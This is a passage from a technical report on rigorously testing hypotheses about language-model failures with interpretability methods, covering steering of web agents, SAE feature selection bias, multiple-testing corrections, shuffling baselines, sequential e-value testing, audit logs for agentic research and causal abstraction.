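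The patched activation also has a value of h₂ that never occurs on ordinary inputs. Steering can cause the same problem if the added direction is too strong, and so can Astra's edit, which reverses a signal and makes it five times as large. The later layers then receive input unlike any they received in training, and their response may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. A tester can reduce this risk by recording the feature's values on a few thousand ordinary texts and keeping the intervention within that range. For the same reason, if zero is unusual for a feature, replacing the feature with its average value is often better than setting it to zero.

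Other components can hide a cause instead. Suppose "dates" and "Bible verses" each lower m by 2, and m would be 1 without them. Removing "dates" then raises m from −3 to −1, so the answer stays wrong, but the change in m reveals the effect. An effect is harder to detect if a later component reacts to the removal by pushing more strongly towards the wrong answer. The tester can then remove the feature while holding the later components at their original values, which shows the feature's direct effect on the output. A null result from ablation alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays no part.

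### Web agents that invent page elements

These difficulties grow when the failure comes from ordinary use of a model. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it browsed live websites. At each step they gave it a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 choices weren't on the list. For instance, to find a used car, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

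A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these inventions before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At these rates, steering would correct about 277 of 1,000 typical actions and spoil about 47.

Interventions on particular components did much worse. The best of many combinations strengthened the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones, or about 29 corrected and 16 spoiled per 1,000 actions. Strengthening the heads in layer 27 as well corrected 5.9% and spoiled 27.6%. Valid actions are twice as common as invented ones, so this version would spoil far more actions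 than it corrected.

The researchers also tried to create the failure by multiplying the output of one MLP at a time by ten, on steps where the model had chosen a valid action. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but they were strings like "VA R-1000000000". The invalid actions the model produces without intervention are well-formed and reflect a plan, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". If the test of sufficiency had only counted invalid actions, some of the MLPs would have passed even though they produced a different kind of error.

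Patching showed that the list of actions matters, but not which property of it leads the model to invent an action. When the researchers added noise to the list, the probability of "Search", a common start of an invented action, fell to 0.33. It stayed at about 0.67 when they added noise to the task description. Restoring the output of a single attention or MLP layer raised the probability by at most 0.075. In half of the valid steps, corrupting the list didn't change the model's choice, because the model had already used the same element and could recover it from its own history.

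A direct comparison would need two runs that differ in only one respect, as with the dates written in digits and in words. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list. The model then produced an action that wasn't on the list in only 38% of cases. Even when it did, the two runs led to different pages, so the later steps could not be compared.

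The steering result is still the strongest in the study, but it may not identify the cause. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering effect, so the direction appears to depend partly on the format of the list. A tester who had used only one format could not have discovered this.

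## How choosing favourable features produces false confirmation, and how to prevent it

An SAE has tens of thousands of features, and a tester who searches all of them will nearly always find some that fit the hypothesis. Reporting only those features can make a false hypothesis look confirmed and a true one look stronger than it is. This feature selection bias can affect scores, labels and interventions.

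### What chance produces in a large dictionary

Suppose a dictionary has 45,000 features, none of them related to whether the model answers correctly. For each feature, a tester compares the model's accuracy on questions where the feature is active with its accuracy on the rest. Each test is run at the 5% level, so it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. About 0.05 × 45,000 = 2,250 features will pass, and for about half of those, the model will seem to do worse when the feature is active.

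The strongest false alarms will look convincing. Among 45,000 independent results that are pure noise, the most extreme typically lies a little over four standard errors from zero. Suppose the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and each feature is active on 100 of them. On average, 60 of those 100 answers will be correct, with a standard error of about 4.7. For the worst-looking feature, only about 40 will be correct. A tester who reported this feature alone could say that accuracy is 40% when it is active and 62% when it isn't, and that chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries. That probability is right for one feature chosen at random, but chance alone would typically produce a gap about this large in the worst of 45,000 features.

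If 1% of the feature labels mention time, that makes 450 features. If the scores are pure noise, about 45 of these will fall in the worst-scoring tenth of the dictionary. Someone who believes the model is bad with time could quote two of them, as Competency Gaps did for Llama, but two examples don't show a weakness when about 45 would be expected by chance. The test is whether clearly more than a tenth of the time features fall in the worst-scoring tenth. If features were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of √(450 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.4, so 50 would be unremarkable and 70 would be very rare. Real features often respond to the same questions and score low together, so the count varies more than this.

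Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose several features are each associated with a true drop in accuracy of five percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of five points. Most of the measured drops won't be significant. The significant ones must be at least 9.8 points, and they average about 12.5, two and a half times the true drop.

### How a few free choices multiply

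Features are not the only thing a tester can choose after seeing results. A modest study of one weakness might leave all of these open:

| Choice | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 5, 12 or 19 | 3 |
| SAE | Two training runs with different random seeds | 2 |
| Combining token strengths | Average of all tokens, or of the three largest | 2 |
| Threshold for "active" | Any activation above zero, or only strong ones | 2 |
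| Benchmark | Three sets of questions about dates | 3 |
| Label | The first one, or a revision | 2 |
| Steering strength | Four multiples of the feature's direction | 4 |
| Failures to report | All wrong answers, or only those that mention a date | 2 |

A tester who has settled on a single feature but not on the layer, the token rule or the threshold can still run 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. If these were independent and there were no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. With the SAE and the benchmark open as well, there would be 72 analyses and the chance would be over 97%. In practice the analyses share questions and activations, so the true chance is lower, though still well above 5%. Leaving all eight choices open allows 1,152 combinations, and a free choice of feature multiplies that by 45,000.

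A tester can choose favourable features in good faith. If they find nothing at layer 19, they may reasonably think that the model processes dates in an earlier layer and try layer 5. But they would not have looked for a reason to try another layer if layer 19 had given the expected result.

### Circular analysis and the dead salmon

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans, which divide the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned against "circular analysis", also known as double dipping, in which a researcher selects voxels that seem to respond to something and then uses the same scans to measure how strongly they respond. The measured response will look too strong, because the selection favours voxels where noise happened to increase it.

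The same thing happens with the 45,000 noise features. If a tester picked the 20 most closely tied to wrong answers and measured the model's accuracy on the same 1,000 questions when each was active, it would average about 43%. On new questions it would be 60%, the same as for everything else.

A second warning from 2009 concerned the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested a great many voxels without correcting for their number. The researchers made this mistake deliberately. It differs from double dipping, but someone who searches an SAE for suspicious features can easily make both mistakes.

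The researchers repeated the demonstration with BERT, an older language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Several were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations.

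Correction doesn't help with their other result. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from the activations of a trained BERT, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then did the same with 100 randomly initialised copies, and the probes on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer. This is probably because random weights still give "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with bad reviews.

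A probe meant to find temporal reasoning may read the year from "the treaty of 1834" just by reading the digits, which an untrained network also passes on. In a related experiment, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model, Pythia-160M. Probes on the token vectors, before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. After the vectors had passed through random layers, the figure was about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, so training had added something, but much of what the probes could read was already in the token vectors.

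### Features of networks that have learned nothing

SAEs have the same weakness as probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the labels identified the tokens that activate each feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest. When the researchers gave the model fresh noise for each token, so that the same word no longer had the same vector, scores fell almost to chance.

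However, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A random network could therefore easily contain a feature accurately labelled "the word 'minutes'", but would be less likely to contain one that responds to durations in any wording. Label scores alone don't distinguish these two kinds of feature.

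Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version the directions in the dictionary stayed at their random starting values, in another they could move only a limited distance, and in a third the encoder stayed random. These restricted SAEs came close to normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The case against SAEs is limited, though, because the restricted ones still learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned concept, far more than two random directions would have.

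The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four types of SAE they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variation. If real activations are similar, an SAE may well have a feature that represents years but none for something as specific as "the second event mentioned happened first". In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a widely used set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

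A tester can use a random network as a baseline for a weakness hypothesis. An untrained network gives no sensible answers to mark, so the tester keeps the real model's marks and takes only the features from a random copy. If the copy's features predict the real model's errors as well as the real model's own features do, the wording of the questions is enough to predict those errors, and the features are not evidence about how the model processes time. This baseline requires training another SAE, or several if the tester wants to know how much the baseline varies. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each of theirs. Beating the baseline is only weak support for the hypothesis, since a trained model's feature could do so by tracking the difficulty of the questions.

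### Choosing on one set of questions and testing on another

The easiest protection is to fix the criterion for choosing features before looking at any scores, even for something as simple as which labels count as being about time. Suppose 200 of the 450 time labels are borderline, such as "quarterly earnings reports" or "breakfast foods". If the scores are pure noise, the worst-scoring tenth will include 20 of these 200 labels and 25 of the other 250. A tester who has seen the scores might accept those 20 as being about time and drop the other 180 borderline labels. That leaves 45 low scorers out of 270, or 17% instead of 10%, which would be highly significant if the tester had fixed the list beforehand.

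A fixed criterion can miss features that nobody thought of in advance. To look for these, a tester can explore one set of questions and keep another for the test. On the first set, the tester may try any layer or threshold and choose, for example, the 20 features most closely tied to errors. On the second, those 20 features and every other setting stay fixed. If none of the 20 were related to errors, about one would still pass at the 5% level by chance, so the tester should divide the level by the number of features and require p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each.

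Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their system, HypotheSAEs, uses a language model to label the features that predict an outcome such as readers' engagement, as described earlier for news headlines. For the headlines, it used 8,800 examples to train the SAE and select features, 1,000 to tune settings, and 4,400 for the final test. It selects features using a regression that penalises the size of its coefficients, and increases the penalty until exactly 20 features remain. Once these have labels, such as "asks a question directly to the reader", another language model marks which held-out texts fit each label.

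The final regression therefore tests the labels rather than the features they came from. Across three datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress), 45 of 60 labels predicted the outcome at the 0.0025 significance level. The best of three competing methods produced 24 such labels. If none of the 60 labels were related to the outcome, the expected number reaching that level would be 0.15, so chance can't explain the result.

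Movva and colleagues also prove how much of a feature's evidence its label inherits. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. The same difference for the label is at least S − δ, where

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and sensitivity) / (the smaller share of texts without the concept or without the activation).

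For the earlier "durations" feature, which has 40% precision and 60% sensitivity, δ is 0.6 / 0.97 ≈ 0.62. Even if the model's accuracy were 50 points lower when this feature is active, the formula would guarantee nothing about questions that mention durations. A tester would have to mark those questions directly, as HypotheSAEs does with its labels.

HypotheSAEs is a good example of the order in which to carry out the steps, but its features are not mechanistic evidence because they come from a separate model's representation of the text, as BehaviorBox's do. HypotheSAEs uses text embeddings (lists of 1,536 numbers) from an OpenAI model.

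Holding data out also makes the test less sensitive, because splitting 2,000 questions in half increases the standard error by about 41%. The held-out questions must differ in substance from the others. If a benchmark contains the same word problem with different names, both halves will include it, and a chance failure in one will repeat in the other. Errors in the answer key and differences in difficulty carry over too. The held-out questions can be used only once. If the 20 features fail and the tester picks 20 others, the next test needs new questions.

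### Correcting for the number of features

A tester who doesn't want to split the data can test every feature and raise the standard of proof. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 45,000 features, the threshold for each test is 0.05/45,000 ≈ 0.0000011, or about 4.9 standard errors. In the example with 100 active questions per feature, a weakness would be confirmed only if the model got 37 or fewer right instead of the usual 60. For 20 features chosen in advance, 46 or fewer would be enough.

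The strict limit misses most real weaknesses of moderate size. If the model's true accuracy with a feature active were 45%, the feature would pass more than half the time under a correction for 20 features, but only about one time in 15 under a correction for 45,000. A tester interested only in features related to time could reasonably correct for those 450, provided the list was fixed beforehand.

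False discovery rate control is more lenient. It allows some false alarms but limits their average share among the features that pass. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m,

where q is the share of false alarms that the tester will accept. The first k features pass. Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.041 and 0.09, with the other four above 0.2. With q at 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.05 and no later one is below its own, so five features pass. Bonferroni would pass only the first.

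The guarantee applies to the whole list of features that pass, not to a selection from it. If 200 of 45,000 features pass with q at 10%, about 20 of them may be false alarms. A tester who reports only the four with labels about time can't say that at most a tenth of these are false, because all four could be among the 20. The standard procedure can also fail when features are correlated in certain ways, and SAE features are heavily correlated.

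Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, accounts for correlations between features by building an artificial "knockoff" of each one, with the same correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. A feature passes only if it predicts the outcome better than its knockoff by a sufficient margin. Of 512 often-active features in Pythia-70M, 129 passed as predictors of sentiment at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false. That rate is guaranteed only if the knockoffs are realistic, and Enkhbayar built them as if the features followed a bell curve. SAE features are zero on most texts and never negative, so a bell curve can't fit them closely.

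### Shuffling the marks

The corrections above assume that the tester knows how many tests there were and how the features vary. Shuffling the failure labels requires neither. The tester gives each question the mark of another question picked at random, which breaks any connection between the activations and the errors. The tester then reruns the whole search and records its best result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula for B such reruns, which also works for random networks:

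p = (1 + number of reruns at least as good as the real result) / (B + 1)

Suppose that 70 of the 450 time features are in the worst-scoring tenth. If the features were independent, this would be almost four standard deviations above the expected 45. The tester shuffles the marks 100 times, recomputes all 45,000 scores each time, and finds 70 or more time features in the worst tenth in 12 of the reruns. The p-value is 13/101 ≈ 0.13, so the result is unremarkable. Counts this high can occur by chance if a few dozen questions about cooking times activate a large share of the time features. When those questions happen to get bad marks, the scores of all those features fall together.

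"The whole search" has to include every choice that depended on the marks. If the tester tried three layers and reported the one with the highest count, each rerun must also take the highest of three. Rerunning only the final calculation for the chosen layer would treat it as the only layer tried. An automated search is easier to rerun than a human one, because a person who drops a threshold on a hunch can't repeat that decision 100 times.

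The method takes little compute for scores, because the activations don't depend on the marks and the tester can store them once and reuse them. If the search includes ablation or steering, every rerun may need new runs of the model. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, which is low enough for significance at the 5% level. With 100 shuffles, it falls to 0.0099.

Free shuffling doesn't deal with the difficulty confound. If questions about durations are harder, their real marks will be lower, while the shuffled marks will be spread evenly over easy and hard questions. The search will then find a significant result for durations that is really due to difficulty. The remedy is to shuffle marks only among questions of similar difficulty from the same benchmark, so that hard questions keep low marks in every rerun. If the measure of difficulty is inaccurate, some of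 the confound will remain.

Shuffling can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The output is still correct with B switched off, so A seems to explain everything, but the same is true of B with A switched off. Both findings would pass any test against chance. Separating the two explanations requires a further intervention, setting A to 1 when the input is 0, which changes the output in a way that an explanation mentioning only B can't predict.

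### Repeating the search with other SAEs

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with its closest partner in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. In a smaller SAE trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

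A tester could therefore find a feature that fits the hypothesis and label it accurately, yet be unable to find it again after retraining the SAE. For example, one feature had a label about definite articles and other words common in legal language, and the label scored 0.91. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

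But a missing feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different, the dictionary was smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. The unstable features were active less often and mattered less. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features' labels also tended to describe fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

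Taken together, though, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same part of the activation space. This can happen when two SAEs divide the same information differently. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles to each other, and another has a feature exactly midway between the three. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, below the cut-off of 0.7, so it counts as missing from the first SAE, even though the first SAE can reproduce it perfectly by adding its three features together.

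It therefore makes sense to repeat the search with several SAEs and compare the results for time features as a group, as well as looking for one particular feature. With five SAEs, the tester can report the share of time features in the worst-scoring tenth for each. Shares of 16%, 9%, 11%, 8% and 12% would suggest that the 16% was luck, and a tester who published only the first result would have a false finding. This works only if the SAEs have different seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, all the SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

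Even perfect agreement between the five SAEs doesn't rule out errors caused by the choice of questions, because features in all five are scored using the same questions and marks. If the model happened to do badly on the questions about cooking times, features for cooking times will score low in every dictionary. Testing whether a finding depends on the questions therefore requires new questions, since new SAEs only test whether it depends on the dictionary.

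### Adding tests as the evidence comes in

An AI agent rarely plans all its tests in advance. It runs one, looks at the result and designs another. If it stops as soon as one test passes at the 5% level, it will "confirm" a false hypothesis about 40% of the time within ten independent tests.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system called POPPER that lets an agent continue without inflating this risk. One language-model agent proposes an experiment that could count against the null hypothesis (that there is no effect), and another carries it out and returns a p-value. POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

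e = κp^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p. The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

An agent running repeated tests can be thought of as a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets all the money it has on each test. If there is no effect, the odds are fair or worse, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, even if the agent can stop whenever it likes. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the money unchanged, a p-value of 1 halves it, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by five.

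In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein of the immune system. The first test gave p = 1, so the product fell to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, and the product reached 30.78, enough to accept the hypothesis. (That total fits only if the failed test also counted as 0.5, which is a cautious choice.)

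The drawback is that each test must meet a higher standard. A single experiment would need p ≤ 0.000625 to reach 20 alone. The guarantee depends on three conditions. The agent must choose each test without having seen the data the test will use. It must base its decision to stop only on results it already has. And if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every separate test must also be true.

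Weakness hypotheses can easily break the last condition. Suppose the main null hypothesis is that the model reasons about time as well as about anything else, and the agent tests it by comparing accuracy on date questions with accuracy on the rest of a benchmark. If the date questions are harder, accuracy on them will be lower even if the model has no special trouble with time. Three such tests with p = 0.01 would give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and POPPER would accept a false hypothesis even though every calculation was correct.

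### Keeping a record of every candidate

POPPER's error rate applies to one hypothesis. If an agent runs it on 16 hypotheses and reports the one that succeeds, the reader needs to know about the other 15. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which records each hypothesis in a log that the agent can add to but not erase.

Each log entry starts with a hypothesis and the agent's estimate of the probability that it is true. The agent may change this estimate only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability is at least 0.8, or refuted once it is at most 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but must give a reason. When it refines a hypothesis or merges several into one, the log records where the new version came from. A tester could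 use the same log for features and write down every layer, threshold and label tried, which takes little effort beyond doing it consistently.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about crystal structures. In one run, the agent recorded 16 hypotheses and left none open. An agent that only planned and replanned spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and never explicitly revised a belief, so a reader couldn't tell which result had changed its conclusions.

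The log shows an agent's reasoning, but the agent assigns the probabilities itself, so they may be wrong. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. The researchers point out that the agent may have reserved high estimates for good hypotheses, or it may not have tested its favourites severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, so a typical one met the threshold for support before the agent had attached any new evidence to it.

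Even a reader who distrusts the probabilities can use the number of entries to correct for multiple tests. For 16 hypotheses, Bonferroni lowers the allowed error rate for each from 5% to 0.05/16 ≈ 0.3%. In POPPER, the product of e-values would then have to reach 320 instead of 20, so the ZAP70 result of 30.78 would not be enough if it were the best of 16.

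## What counts as confirmation

Correcting for the number of tests guards against mistaking chance results for a weakness, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The questions may be unusually hard, or the model may fail for a reason nobody has suggested. Evidence confirms a weakness hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if the other explanations are.

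### How much a result should change

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a weakness with durations. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a new result as

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the earlier probability, a is the chance of the result if the hypothesis is true, and b is its chance if the hypothesis is false. The chances in this table are invented:

| Result | If true | If false | New probability |
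|---|---|---|---|
| The tester finds some matching feature | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| The tester finds none | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| A prediction fixed in advance succeeds | 70% | 5% | 86% |
| The prediction fails | 30% | 95% | 12% |

A search of a large dictionary nearly always turns up a matching feature, so finding one raises the probability that the explanation is correct by only about one percentage point. The likelihood ratio, a/b, is about 1.06 for the matching feature and 14 for the successful prediction.

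The 5% in the third row assumes that only luck could make the prediction succeed if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the prediction was that accuracy on new questions would be lower when the "durations" feature is active. The difficulty confound could lead to the same result. If the confound has half of the remaining 70% probability and would also produce the result 70% of the time, the chance of the result if the hypothesis is false rises to 37.5%. A successful prediction then raises the probability of the hypothesis only to 44%, while the confound rises from 35% to 52% and remains more likely.

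The starting probability matters too. If only one in twenty of an AI system's proposals is true, the same likelihood ratio of 14 raises a proposal from 5% to 42%. Results that tend to occur together shouldn't count twice. A tester who starts at 50%, repeats the test at the next layer and multiplies 14 by 14 gets 99%, which is too high because neighbouring layers have such similar activations that the second success was almost certain after the first.

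A tester can rarely justify a figure of 70% over one of 60%. But using even rough figures requires the tester to ask what each rival explanation predicts, while calculating a p-value does not.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The grading below is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard. It lists six kinds of evidence and the strongest claim each supports.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Still open |
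|---|---|---|
| Replicated failure on matched items | The model gets more questions wrong with eight-digit dates than with the same dates in words | Why it does |
| Association on held-out data | This feature's activity predicts errors on new questions | What the feature responds to, and whether the model uses it |
| Verified label | The feature responds to years, with a stated sensitivity and precision | Whether it has anything to do with the errors |
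| Specific causal effect | Changing this feature changes these answers, and similar changes to comparable features don't | Whether the errors normally arise this way |
| Elimination of named rivals | Of the explanations on the list, only this one fits the results | Explanations missing from the list |
| Success on new inputs or models | The explanation also predicts errors in another date format, or in another model | Everything outside the tested range |

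A tester can have a later kind of evidence without an earlier one. For example, steering had a causal effect, correcting most of the web agent's invented actions, but the researchers hadn't established what the steering direction represents. Bohacek and colleagues used the same questions to select features about time and to score them, so the low scores they report don't reach any of the six grades.

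To claim that a model gets dates wrong because it misreads the year, a tester needs to show that the errors occur where that explanation predicts, that the internal feature labelled as the misreading does represent it, and that changing the feature changes the errors. The tester also needs to rule out other explanations. Finding the same cause in a second model would extend the claim to that model, but not finding it wouldn't count against the claim about the first, since two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

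### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Two formal methods are stricter tests than a single intervention because they check whether a whole description of a computation predicts the effects of many interventions.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations between inputs whose differences should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model ignores "before" and "after" and always names the event mentioned first. A tester could copy the activations at "After" in "After Ben arrived, Ana left" into a run on "Before Ben arrived, Ana left". If the hypothesis is true, the model's answer should stay the same, even when that answer is wrong. The tester counts how often the model keeps its original answer across many swaps.

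How informative a pass is depends on which swaps the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that every difference is relevant allows no swaps, so it passes automatically. Average accuracy can also hide a failure, because swaps may correct some answers and spoil others, leaving the average unchanged. The tester should therefore compare each answer before and after the swap.

Causal abstraction compares the network with an explicit algorithm. For example, an algorithm for deciding who acted first might set a variable v to record whether the event mentioned first also happened first, and then use v to pick a name. In "Before Ben arrived, Ana left", v is false, so the algorithm answers Ana. If v instead takes its value from "After Tom sang, Eve danced", where it is true, the algorithm answers Ben. The tester makes the same change in the network by copying only the part of the activation that supposedly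 holds v from the second sentence's run into the first's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of sentence pairs for which the network then gives the algorithm's answer.

To find the part that holds v, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that v has its own entries. The most common method, distributed alignment search, usually restricts the map to rotations and trains it to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that such maps are not unique. A good match also doesn't establish where the network represents v, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026). A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore gives each variable a separate group of neurons.

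The algorithm must also give the same outputs as the network on ordinary inputs, so a tester who wants to explain a weakness has to write down an algorithm that makes the model's mistakes.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A tester can check the hypothesis that a small circuit produces a behaviour by testing the circuit directly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces three strict tests and applies them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits built by hand into small models, and the other four were ones researchers had discovered in trained models.

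| Test | What the circuit must do | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do better than the full model on about half the questions and worse on the rest | Both synthetic ones |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind when removed, so that the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Both synthetic ones and one for repeating earlier text |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as randomly added ones | The same three and one for completing code documentation |

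One of the two circuits that failed every test is for predicting years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of this circuit's connections without making it less faithful to the model. But the circuit isn't arbitrary, since it reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections.

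Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a difference. The equivalence test counts a win rate between 40% and 60% as equivalent. With only 20 questions, a circuit that did worse than the model on 75% of all such questions would still pass about three times in four. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. They found that removing the circuit that handles years could do more damage than removing the whole model, an artefact of how they replaced the missing activations.

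The choice of search settings can change which circuit is found. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) fixed an analysis plan and then searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence (such as who received the apple). The search used 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. About 48% of these circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Two circuits picked at random were mainly in different layer groups (early, middle or late) 57% of the time.

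Much of this disagreement comes from the circuits' different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, disagreement was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the search does better than chance. The study covers only one model and one task, but a tester who says that date errors arise in the late layers should still check whether this holds under other reasonable settings.

### When incompatible explanations pass the same test

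Even with fixed settings, a test can accept several explanations that contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also tried starting from algorithms, and two candidate algorithms produced 159 perfect alignments with the network. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

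These counts overstate the problem for weakness hypotheses, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on the order of mention may not care which neurons are involved. But both candidate algorithms passed, and that ambiguity matters. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, so the counts may not keep growing in a language model that does thousands of things.

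*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection to alignment maps. It proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from its activation and arranging the entries so that each swap leads to the required answer.

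They showed that this can happen in practice with the indirect-object task. Flexible maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the correct algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task. This is a particular danger when explaining failures, because a tester could conclude that a model computes the order of events correctly and then ignores it, when in fact the map computes the order.

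One remedy is to test the map on different material. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends this choice, since its authors knew of no pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

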